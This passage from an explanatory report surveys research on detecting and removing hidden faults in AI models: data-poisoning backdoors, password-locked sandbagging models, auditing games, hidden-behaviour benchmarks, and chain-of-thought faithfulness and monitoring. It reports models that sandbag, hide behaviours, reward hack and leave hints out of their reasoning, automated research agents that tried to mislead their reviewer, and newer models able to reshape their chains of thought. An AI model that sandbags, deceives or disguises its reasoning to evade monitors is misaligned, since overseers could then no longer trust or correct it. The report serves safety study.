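How the saboteur gets the backdoor into the model also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies attackers who only *poison* the training data, by including inputs with a hidden pattern and labelling them with the response they want. Kaneko calls the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger the *verifier*. The attacker relies on training to instil this rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If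 the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will fail to install it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He used two rules of the same form, both based on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded. When he drew the whole key at random, which makes recovering the rule as hard as solving a standard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

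The result is reassuring about outsiders who slip bad data into a training set, but less so about a dishonest developer, who can write a backdoor directly into the weights or, as in the white-box theorem, tamper with the random numbers used in training. Kaneko also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, perhaps from investigating an incident. He claims only that the defender can reconstruct the rule, and treats detecting a backdoor as a separate problem.

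An overseer who cannot detect a backdoor in the finished model might check how the developer trained it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or demand a mathematical proof that the developer ran the agreed training procedure. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. Checking the training also works only if the customer already knows what procedure to ask for, so it does not help a bank that hired the developer for the developer's expertise.

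### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none. Their method builds on a technique from the 1980s for correcting programs that give the right answer on most inputs.

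A small example shows how it works. Suppose a program should multiply a number by 3, using only the numbers 0 to 999 and starting again from 0 after 999. It computes a linear function *f*, so the correct answers satisfy

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

for every *r*. An attacker has corrupted ten of the 1,000 inputs, or 1 per cent, including *x* = 250, where the right answer is 750. The defender does not ask the program about 250. Instead she picks a random number, say 613, and asks about 863 (which is 250 + 613) and about 613. The program returns 589 and 839. Subtracting gives −250, which is the same as 750 when the numbers wrap around at 1,000.

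Each of the two questions is a random number that the attacker cannot predict, so each has a 1 per cent chance of landing on an input the attacker corrupted. The combined answer is therefore wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. The defender repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the majority answer. With five repetitions, the majority is wrong less than once in 12,000 times, and with eleven, less than once in 30 million.

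The defence depends on errors being rare, which ordinary testing can establish. Random tests would probably miss a particular corrupted input, but they give a good estimate of how many inputs are corrupted, so the defender does not have to trust the developer on this point. She does need to know that the right answers follow a linear rule, because the subtraction relies on it.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of this idea work for three classes of function. In each case, the correct answers must be close to a function in that class, and the inputs must be uniformly distributed, meaning all are equally likely.

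The simplest class consists of linear functions of ordinary decimal numbers. The random shift in the example fails here because adding *r* may produce a number outside the range that the model handles. The replacement method picks two random points on a straight line with the input and extrapolates from the model's answers at those points to the input. It repeats this and takes the median of the results. This procedure magnifies small errors, so with 1,000 input variables, the model's answers on most inputs must be about 20,000 times more precise than the answer the defender wants to guarantee.

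The same approach works for polynomials, which also contain squares, cubes and products of the variables, but the error grows much more. For 1,000 variables and terms up to the third power, the formula for this growth gives a factor of roughly 700 billion, not counting an unspecified constant. Goldwasser and colleagues show that such steep growth is unavoidable in a closely related problem.

The functions in the remaining class, which the paper calls *Fourier-heavy*, take yes-or-no inputs. They include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. For these functions, the method can produce an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time.

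Large language models fall far outside all three classes. Their inputs are sentences, which are not uniformly distributed, and nobody knows a simple formula for the right answer to an arbitrary question. A user with a question about a tax rule could not add a random question to it and then subtract the random question's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence, and leave open whether real-world data contain broader classes of function that could be treated the same way.

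They also prove that the method cannot work for everything, because if the correct answers follow no pattern, cleaning a suspect model takes about as many examples as training a new one. Christiano and colleagues found a similar limit for defenders who can read the model's weights.

A defender with enough resources can always discard the model and train a new one from trusted data. Repairs that take fewer resources are less certain to work. Training the suspect model a little further may not remove a backdoor, since the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues constructs backdoors that survive further training. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers can also fail, because an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can corrupt all the inputs around the target.

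There are also impossibility proofs about control. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filters for harmful requests and answers face serious computational barriers if they treat the model as a black box. The paper concludes that developers cannot make a model safe by leaving all the judgment to a separate filter. Filtering may require some access to the model's internals.

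There is also a proof that favours correction. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports that Gluch and Goldwasser found generative tasks, such as producing text, in which detecting a malicious input is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the model's output. For classification, which has few possible outputs, the paper describes generating an answer and verifying one as equivalent. The proof shows that such generative tasks exist, but not how many practical tasks are like them.

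### Which mistakes a controller can afford

A controller can often safely tolerate false alarms that would make an auditor's report wrong. Suppose a regulator examines 1,000 sound models and ten with backdoors, using a test that catches 90% of the backdoored models but also flags 5% of the sound ones. The test flags nine models with backdoors and 50 without. An auditor who reports that all 59 have backdoors is wrong about 50 of them. If the regulator keeps all 59 out of hospitals, it blocks nine of the ten backdoored models, and wrongly excluding the 50 sound ones doesn't expose any patients to a backdoor. A stricter test could catch the tenth, but it would flag more sound models and make the auditor's report even less accurate.

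The same difference offers a way around Rice's theorem, which rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. A controller can run the programs it can prove safe and refuse all the others, including many harmless ones. An auditor can likewise answer "unknown" in difficult cases, but that doesn't tell anyone whether the model in question is safe.

In Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem, containment requires the controller to let harmless actions through, so a machine sealed off from the world with no way to communicate might hurt nobody but would not count as contained.

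The practical reason for their definition is that refusing has drawbacks. They want AI to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and a sealed machine could do none of this. In the regulator's case, hospitals lose 50 sound models, some of which might have saved lives. Refusing may also be unsafe. A program that balances an electricity grid may cause a blackout if it stops whenever it is unsure. A controller can err towards refusing only if it has a safe state to fall back on.

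To refuse less often without accepting more danger, the controller has to know more about the system. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other processes, puts a limit on what it can do otherwise. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, include this among the proven theorems they survey. Roughly, it says:

extra reduction in uncertainty from watching a system ≤ information gained by watching it

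Suppose a model can fail in eight equally likely ways, each needing a different remedy. A controller who learns nothing about the fault must apply all eight remedies or guess. One yes-or-no answer can rule out four of the faults, and three answers can identify the right one. The controller may learn enough from the model's outputs or past failures, without examining its internals.

The survey also covers the *good regulator theorem*, which states that the simplest optimal controller of a system must behave as a model of that system. The theorem does not prove that control requires understanding because, as Brcic and Yampolskiy point out, it applies to optimal control, and a controller can be good enough without being optimal. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room comfortable without any model of the building.

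In control theory, a system can be controllable without being observable, or observable without being controllable, so the claim that nobody can control a system's internal state without being able to observe it is too strong. A driver with blacked-out windows could steer a car to any destination if she knew exactly where she had started and nothing disturbed the car on the way. On a real road something would disturb the car, and she would need to see out to correct for it.

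Control is thus easier than diagnosis when refusals have little downside and there is a safe state to fall back on. As that downside grows, the controller needs more of the auditor's knowledge. A regulator needs little information about an unproven chatbot to keep it away from children, but much more to ensure that it answers their questions about medicines and never does so dangerously.

### Claims that AI is unexplainable and uncontrollable

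The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that sufficiently advanced AI can be neither fully explained nor fully controlled. Proofs of both claims would settle much of the debate. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines *unexplainability* to mean that some of an AI's decisions cannot be given an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

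His example is a network that uses 100 facts about a mortgage applicant. An explanation that lists all 100 facts and all the weights is accurate but useless. One that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow but leaves out the other 98, which also affected the decision.

To generalize the argument, Yampolskiy compares explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file without losing any information. No method can shorten every file. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so at least one of the eight has no shorter string left to represent it. He infers that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the full model.

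The counting theorem proves that some strings cannot be shortened, but it does not show that any AI's decision corresponds to one of them, so the inference from it is informal. Trained networks are not random strings, and they work on new cases only because they have picked up regularities in their data. Shorter descriptions are also not always easier to understand, since a compressed file is shorter than the original and much harder to read.

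The conclusion also depends heavily on requiring complete accuracy. A bank could tell the applicant that two facts mattered most, and that those two alone would lead to the same decision in 95 per cent of cases. This explanation would be incomplete but true, and probably enough for her to decide whether to appeal. Yampolskiy considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, but objects that its decisions would be worse, which could itself be dangerous. Caruana's team accepted this drawback when they chose a less accurate model that doctors could read.

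His companion claim, *incomprehensibility*, is that people could not fully understand some explanations even if they were accurate. He supports it mainly with analogies, such as the difficulty of explaining quantum physics to a small child. These analogies make the claim plausible for a mind far beyond ours, but they do not show where the limit lies.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) promises "mathematical proofs" where possible and concludes that the control problem is unsolvable. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he asks for perfect safety. He accepts that people can verify and fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. He leaves the cases in between for later work, and these include most of the systems governments now regulate.

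The survey that he wrote with Brcic rates how well each result has been proven:

| Result | Rating by Brcic and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Proven |
| Uncontainability | Proven |
| Unexplainability | Not proven |
| Incomprehensibility | Yampolskiy's version not proven; another version proven under a narrow definition of comprehension |
| Uncontrollability | Proven, but not rigorously, and "under degenerate conditions" |

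In his own survey, Yampolskiy therefore makes weaker claims for his two main results than their names imply. The better-supported result concerns control, but only under unusual conditions, so the ratings do not show that transparency is the harder problem.

His remaining argument against settling for partial control is that a single failure of a superintelligence could be catastrophic, and at that level of risk, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Yet two systems that could each cause a disaster can still differ greatly in how likely they are to do so. Cutting the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 would raise the chance of avoiding one for a century from about 1 in 38,000 to 99 in 100.

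## Experiments on finding and fixing hidden faults

Proofs about simple networks don't establish how well examiners do with real language models. Examiners are difficult to test on ordinary models, because when an examiner declares one sound, nobody knows whether she is right. Researchers therefore train a model to misbehave in a known way and call it a *model organism*, much as biologists give mice a disease in order to study it. Since the researchers know the right answer, they can count the faults a method finds and misses, measure how often it reports a fault in a sound model, and check whether a repair worked.

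A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident, so a method's score on model organisms (models with planted faults) is only a rough guide to how well it would work on other models.

### Finding the sandbagging models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams, run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged. The other team, the auditors, had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, difficult science questions, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses.

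Each sandbagging model scored below its real ability unless its input contained a password. To prove that the ability was still there, the researchers required each of these models to gain at least ten percentage points on at least one test when given the password. The three honest models had to score no more than five points below the models they came from. Some models also had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, so the auditors could not win by flagging whatever looked strange.

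In the first phase, which took 160 person-hours, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90 per cent for all three honest models, though they may have overstated their confidence because the rules rewarded firm verdicts. They wrote that only Cedar was fit for deployment, but it was sandbagging on a wide range of tests.

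One of the honest models, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the auditors already had for comparison and knew to be sound. The other team had added layers that do nothing, to make the copy look bigger. The auditors expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

The auditors misjudged four of the five models after 160 hours of skilled work, which is a poor basis for certifying models. The result does not prove that they were worse than chance, because coin tosses would get one or none right about 19 per cent of the time. The auditors had done better in a 40-hour trial with simpler models, where they caught one of the two sandbagging models and accused none of the honest ones.

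The auditors did have good evidence against Cedar. They had trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish a model playing an honest character from one playing a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests. But the probes also reacted to double negatives in an honest model, and the auditors largely ignored the results because they could not establish what the probes were detecting. This supports both Amodei's view that a model's internals can reveal what its behaviour hides and Rost's doubt that examiners can yet interpret what they find there.

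### Training the fault away

In the second phase, which lasted 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models. For a given test, they repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct answer written by a stronger model. They reasoned that an honest model would learn little from a single example, while a sandbagging model, which already had the ability, would jump to its true level.

Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. They also stopped suspecting one of the honest models. But they changed their minds about Oak, the other sandbagging model, which they had correctly identified in the first phase. Oak held back only on the hacking exercises, and the auditors ran out of time to train it on one of those. They trained it on other tests, saw no improvement in its hacking and cut their estimate from 93 to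 49 per cent. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly.

After the game, the researchers ran the training that the auditors had missed, and Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 points, so one demonstration of the right task had restored full performance in both sandbagging models. But honest models sometimes improved too. One gained ten points on the science questions, and most became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses because their opponent always replied the same way and they could copy the winning game. Oak's gain was also misleadingly large, since its password raised its score by only 13 points.

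Removing sandbagging was thus easier than detecting it. To remove it, an overseer can train every model without deciding which ones are sandbagging, and improving an honest model does no harm if the aim is to measure what it can do. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it follows similar reasoning. To detect sandbagging, an auditor has to tell a recovered ability from a newly learned one, and the two can look the same.

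Taylor's team knew that the removal had worked because they had the passwords, which a regulator examining an ordinary model would not have. If the model's score rises ten points after training, the regulator cannot tell whether the training recovered all of its hidden ability, recovered part of it or taught it something new. If the score doesn't rise, the model may have had no hidden ability, or the regulator may have used the wrong demonstration, as the auditors did with Oak.

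The regulator can still learn that the model is able to do at least as well as it scores after training. If that is good enough to be dangerous, she can require safeguards without knowing why the earlier score was lower. To declare the model safe, however, she would need to know that it cannot do any better, and training does not tell her that. Proving that a fault is gone therefore requires transparency, even if removing it may not. Taylor and colleagues want better detection methods partly to confirm that attempts at removal succeed.

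Their training method also needs someone who can produce a correct demonstration, which is easy for a science question with a known answer but may be impossible for open-ended research. Training models on different tasks restored Cedar's performance on several tests but barely improved Oak's.

It is also unclear whether the method would work on a model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal. Such a model might perform well whenever it recognised that it was in training and go back to sandbagging elsewhere. But it might also be easier to catch, since it might have to plan its sandbagging in its *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before answering. Cedar and Oak had learned the habit directly, so they had no need to plan. Both also came from the same base model, and Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models, including those in the trial, and one team of auditors are too few to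 estimate how often any method fails.

### Replacing the auditors with an AI agent

A contest between people is hard to repeat because auditors who have learned the answers cannot take part again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that can investigate the same model many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

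The researchers trained four versions of the model for each behaviour, two on sample conversations that showed the behaviour and two on invented documents that described it. They then trained all four not to admit the behaviour when asked, using a stronger method for one model in each pair.

The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a second AI model marked the investigation as a success if any of them was right. With 16 investigations of each model, every tool had 896 chances to prove useful. These are some of the success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report across all the models:

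| Tool the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of many varied text openings | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Summaries of earlier automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool was a black-box one in which a helper model wrote the openings of many different texts and the target model continued them outside the usual chat format. The agent did much worse when it had to write the openings itself, succeeding about as often as with chat alone.

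White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. The tools raised average success in that group from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but lowered it by three to four percentage points in models with the stronger training. Average success across the tools also varied widely by group, from 51.3 per cent in the easiest to 22.2 per cent in the hardest. Nobody knows which group a future model with an accidental fault would resemble.

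So far, reading a model's internals has not given auditors the advantage that Amodei expects, although it has helped in some cases. When the agent investigated one version of a model biased against AI regulation, it discovered the bias in only one of 16 investigations using chat alone. It succeeded in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features related to AI governance and so prompted it to ask about AI policy. With the best black-box tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

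Good evidence often did not lead to a correct answer, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. One hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Making models more honest led them to confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. The human auditors had a similar problem when their probes pointed to Cedar and they did not know whether to trust the result.

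The agent and the main targets were modest models by current standards. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the main targets were versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use their tools better. But more capable targets may be harder to investigate, and training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually.

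AuditBench also cannot measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model, because all 56 of its models had a planted fault. Such false positives were the human auditors' main mistake in the first phase of the sandbagging game. The scoring is generous too, because nine of the agent's ten guesses can be wrong without affecting the result. A regulator who acted on all ten could spend most of her time on false leads.

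Human auditors did better in a game that Anthropic held in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective of *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing what people want. Three of the four teams discovered the objective. The teams had different access to the model, so the result does not measure the value of any one method. The game also did not include honest models designed to trap overly suspicious auditors, which may help explain why the auditors did so much better than in the sandbagging game.

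### Whether explaining a mechanism helps to change it

Auditors have to find out what is wrong with a model, but a developer who already knows may want to locate the fault in the network and repair it there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) changed facts that a model had learned to test whether knowing the location helps. They mostly used GPT-J, an early language model with six billion parameters.

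They located the facts with a method called *causal tracing*. When a model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, it gives the next word a 92 per cent chance of being "Seattle". If the researchers scramble the input for "Space Needle", this falls to 0.1 per cent. They then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns:

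tracing effect = (restored − scrambled) ÷ (original − scrambled)

If the probability came back to 46 per cent, the tracing effect would be about 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

Next, the researchers edited the weights at various layers to replace true facts with false ones, such as changing a university's location from Madrid to Sweden. If the best place to repair a fault is where it is stored, edits should have worked best at the layers where the tracing effect was largest. Across 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

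The main editing method worked almost perfectly at every layer the researchers tried except the last, which left little variation for a fact's location to explain. But tracing explained almost as little when they used other editing methods or tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. It never explained more than about 3 per cent of additional variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up as it passes through the layers, so an edit at one layer can override what another contributes.

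This is evidence that a developer can repair a fault without locating it, at least for simple facts in small models. The researchers still had to know which fact they wanted to change, and they had a precise description of the behaviour, but they did not need to know where it came from.

A comparison of ways to steer a model points in a similar direction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried to make two of Google's Gemma models, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters, bring a chosen concept into their answers. Another model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

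overall score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that received 2, 2 and 1 would score 1.5 overall, and a zero in any category would make the overall score zero. A model that talked about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignored the user's question would therefore score zero.

The most effective way to make a model include a concept in its writing was to tell it to, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Anthropic's Golden Gate demonstration showed that a feature can change what a model writes about, but these results suggest that a sentence in the prompt would have worked better. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at detecting concepts. A much simpler method, which compares a model's average activations with and without the concept, was among the best at detection.

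Prompting controls a model only if the model follows the instruction. A jailbreak can get round the instruction, and a deceptive model might ignore it. Changing a model's activations does not require the model to follow an instruction, so the method may be useful even if it scores lower than prompting on ordinary requests.

The features may also have done badly because researchers had misunderstood what they represented. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them with tags that people had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on labels written by language models. With the new labels, steering came close to one form of fine-tuning, though prompting was still better.

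This is some evidence that understanding a feature better makes it more useful for control. But Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the features that matched best and adjusted each one's strength separately, so part of the improvement may come from choosing features that were easy to steer.

### Repairs by automated researchers

If a fault can be repaired without being fully explained, AI agents might be able to repair it by trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce. These faults included deception, complying with jailbreaks, reward hacking, and *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong.

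For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and use it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks for that fault. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

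share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Training that raised a model's score from 40 to 70 out of 100 would close half the gap to a perfect score. The program combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. It also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

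The agents made progress on all ten faults. To check whether the agents had only taught the models to pass particular tests, Chen and colleagues tested each fault on another benchmark, one the agents had never seen. The agents' best method outperformed the untrained model on all ten. The researchers also used an automated auditing tool called Petri to run longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the trained models did better in almost every comparison. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked with only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

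The faults became less common but did not disappear. In follow-up runs on sycophancy, for example, the agents closed less than a third of the gap. The original target models were also small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, although other agents reduced all ten faults together in models with 32 and 72 billion.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers proposed one. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

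A further experiment came closer to commercial practice. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It raised that version's Petri score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is weaker evidence than the main results, because the researchers judged the agent by the same kind of Petri score it was trying to raise.

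The agents did not need to know how a fault arose inside the model. Against sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods retrained the model on better answers it had produced itself. Against power seeking, 95 per cent trained it to prefer some answers over others. Against jailbreaks, however, the agents combined further training with edits to a pattern of activations that controls whether a model refuses a request. Interpretability researchers had identified this pattern in 2024, so knowledge of the mechanism did contribute to this repair.

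AI agents used for repairs must themselves be monitored. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, as involving cheating. In most cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the paper's reported winning methods came from a detected attempt. The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that others might.

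The agents' success on ten out of ten faults and AuditBench's 58 per cent measure different things, so they do not show that repair is nearly twice as easy as detection. The agents succeeded if they made a fault less common, whereas an auditor had to identify it. The agents also started with much more information than the auditors, because someone had already named each fault, defined it as a specific behaviour and built several ways to measure it.

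The agents therefore needed to know what the faulty behaviour was, though usually not what caused it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no target when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They suggest building a tool that could turn a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test, but someone would still have to discover the fault.

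## Experiments on whether models explain themselves truthfully

A model's account of its reasoning might reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for. Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer. Given a patient's symptoms, such a model might compare two possible illnesses, write that one of them doesn't explain the fever, and recommend a test for the other. An overseer can read this text without examining the network's internals, and can have another model read whatever she doesn't have time for. The chain of thought therefore looks like an easy form of transparency.

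A chain of thought is *faithful* if the reasons stated in it are the ones that produced the answer. It is *monitorable* if a reader can use it to detect a particular behaviour, such as cheating. Text can be monitorable without being faithful. For example, a model might write that it plans to cheat on a programming test but give a false reason, and its overseer would still catch the cheating.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

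Researchers can't check a chain of thought against the model's real reasoning, because that takes place in activations they cannot yet read well, but they can add a known influence on the model's answer and see whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. The six kinds of hint included appeals to a person's opinion and hints placed in the question's metadata.

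According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful accounts tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the models were not leaving out the hint to save space. When the researchers trained models with rewards for following hints, the models mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. Many instead wrote false arguments for the wrong answers, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in Brazil's Exame.

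Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of the six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. A ByteDance model acknowledged the hint least often, in 39.7 per cent of its influenced answers, and a newer DeepSeek model did so most often, in 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did, so developers may be able to improve faithfulness.

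These percentages depend partly on how the answers are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A more fundamental problem is that the hint test may count a truthful explanation as unfaithful. If a hint points to answer B, the model may work out a sound argument for B and rely on it. The written argument may then be a true account of how the model reached its answer, even though the hint influenced its reasoning. Exame describes a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava that compared the hint test with other measures of faithfulness. For some models, more than half of the explanations classed as unfaithful under the hint test were faithful by the other measures.

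*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which researchers change the chain of thought, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the text. Young notes that in an early study of Claude models, the effect of such changes varied greatly from task to task.

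Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when the question is reversed, and give a different line of reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

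For an overseer, the average rate may matter less than which influences a model leaves out. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. A reader who relied on its reasoning would poorly understand how it solved the puzzles, but would notice most attempts to mislead it.

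### Whether a reader can catch misconduct

An overseer trying to stop a model from stealing data can use an incomplete account of the model's reasoning, as long as the account mentions the theft. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends monitoring models' reasoning on this basis. When models cheat, they often write phrases such as "Let's hack", and in some experiments monitors that could read the reasoning caught more cheating than monitors that saw only actions.

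Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why misconduct may show up in a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. The first is that difficult tasks can force a model to write its reasoning down. Nearly all leading models use a design called the *Transformer*, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers to produce each token and can return to earlier layers only through the text already written. A long enough line of reasoning must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. The second reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

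A model's habit of writing out its reasoning is the weaker protection, because training can change it. Even on a difficult task, a model might write down only the harmless steps. Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile, and want developers to measure it, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the tests that OpenAI uses to measure it. One model does a task, and a second model, the *monitor*, reads its chain of thought and answers a question about what it did. The monitor might have to say whether the first model cheated, which steps it took to solve a problem, or whether a planted hint influenced it. For cheating, the score is:

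score = share of cheating caught × share of honest work cleared

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything as cheating scores zero.

Hints are harder to score, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer in 80 of 100 runs with the hint and in 40 of 100 without it, and that the hint therefore caused 40 of the 80 answers, or half. The monitor reports the hint's influence in 48 of the 80, or 60 per cent. Fu and colleagues prove that the share of hint-caused answers it really detected lies between these limits:

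lowest = (share reported + share caused − 1) ÷ share caused = (0.6 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 20%

highest = share reported ÷ share caused = 0.6 ÷ 0.5, which is capped at 100%

The monitor's 48 reports could include all 40 answers that the hint caused, or only eight of them if the other 40 reports are of answers the model would have given anyway. The usual measure gives the upper limit, so it can make a model look much easier to monitor than it is.

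Whether a model writes down its bias also makes a large difference to auditors. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained small models to answer medical questions with one of three biases, such as preferring low doses for Asian patients. They trained the models only on which answer to choose, not on how to explain it. An AI auditor then investigated 163 of these models, and another AI model scored the auditor's description of each bias from 1 to 5.

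The more often a model's reasoning openly relied on the bias, the better the auditor did with black-box access. The correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. Differences between the biases may explain part of this, since the auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least. White-box tools had mixed results, as in AuditBench. All three tools that Wang and colleagues tried helped with the racial bias, but one of them, steering the model towards honesty, made the age bias harder to find.

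### Why newer models are harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models could rarely follow instructions about how to write their chain of thought. This then still looked like a safeguard, because a model that can't change its chain of thought when asked probably can't disguise it either.

By September, this had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often three models follow instructions about their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 per cent. When told to think about something other than the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered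 correctly.

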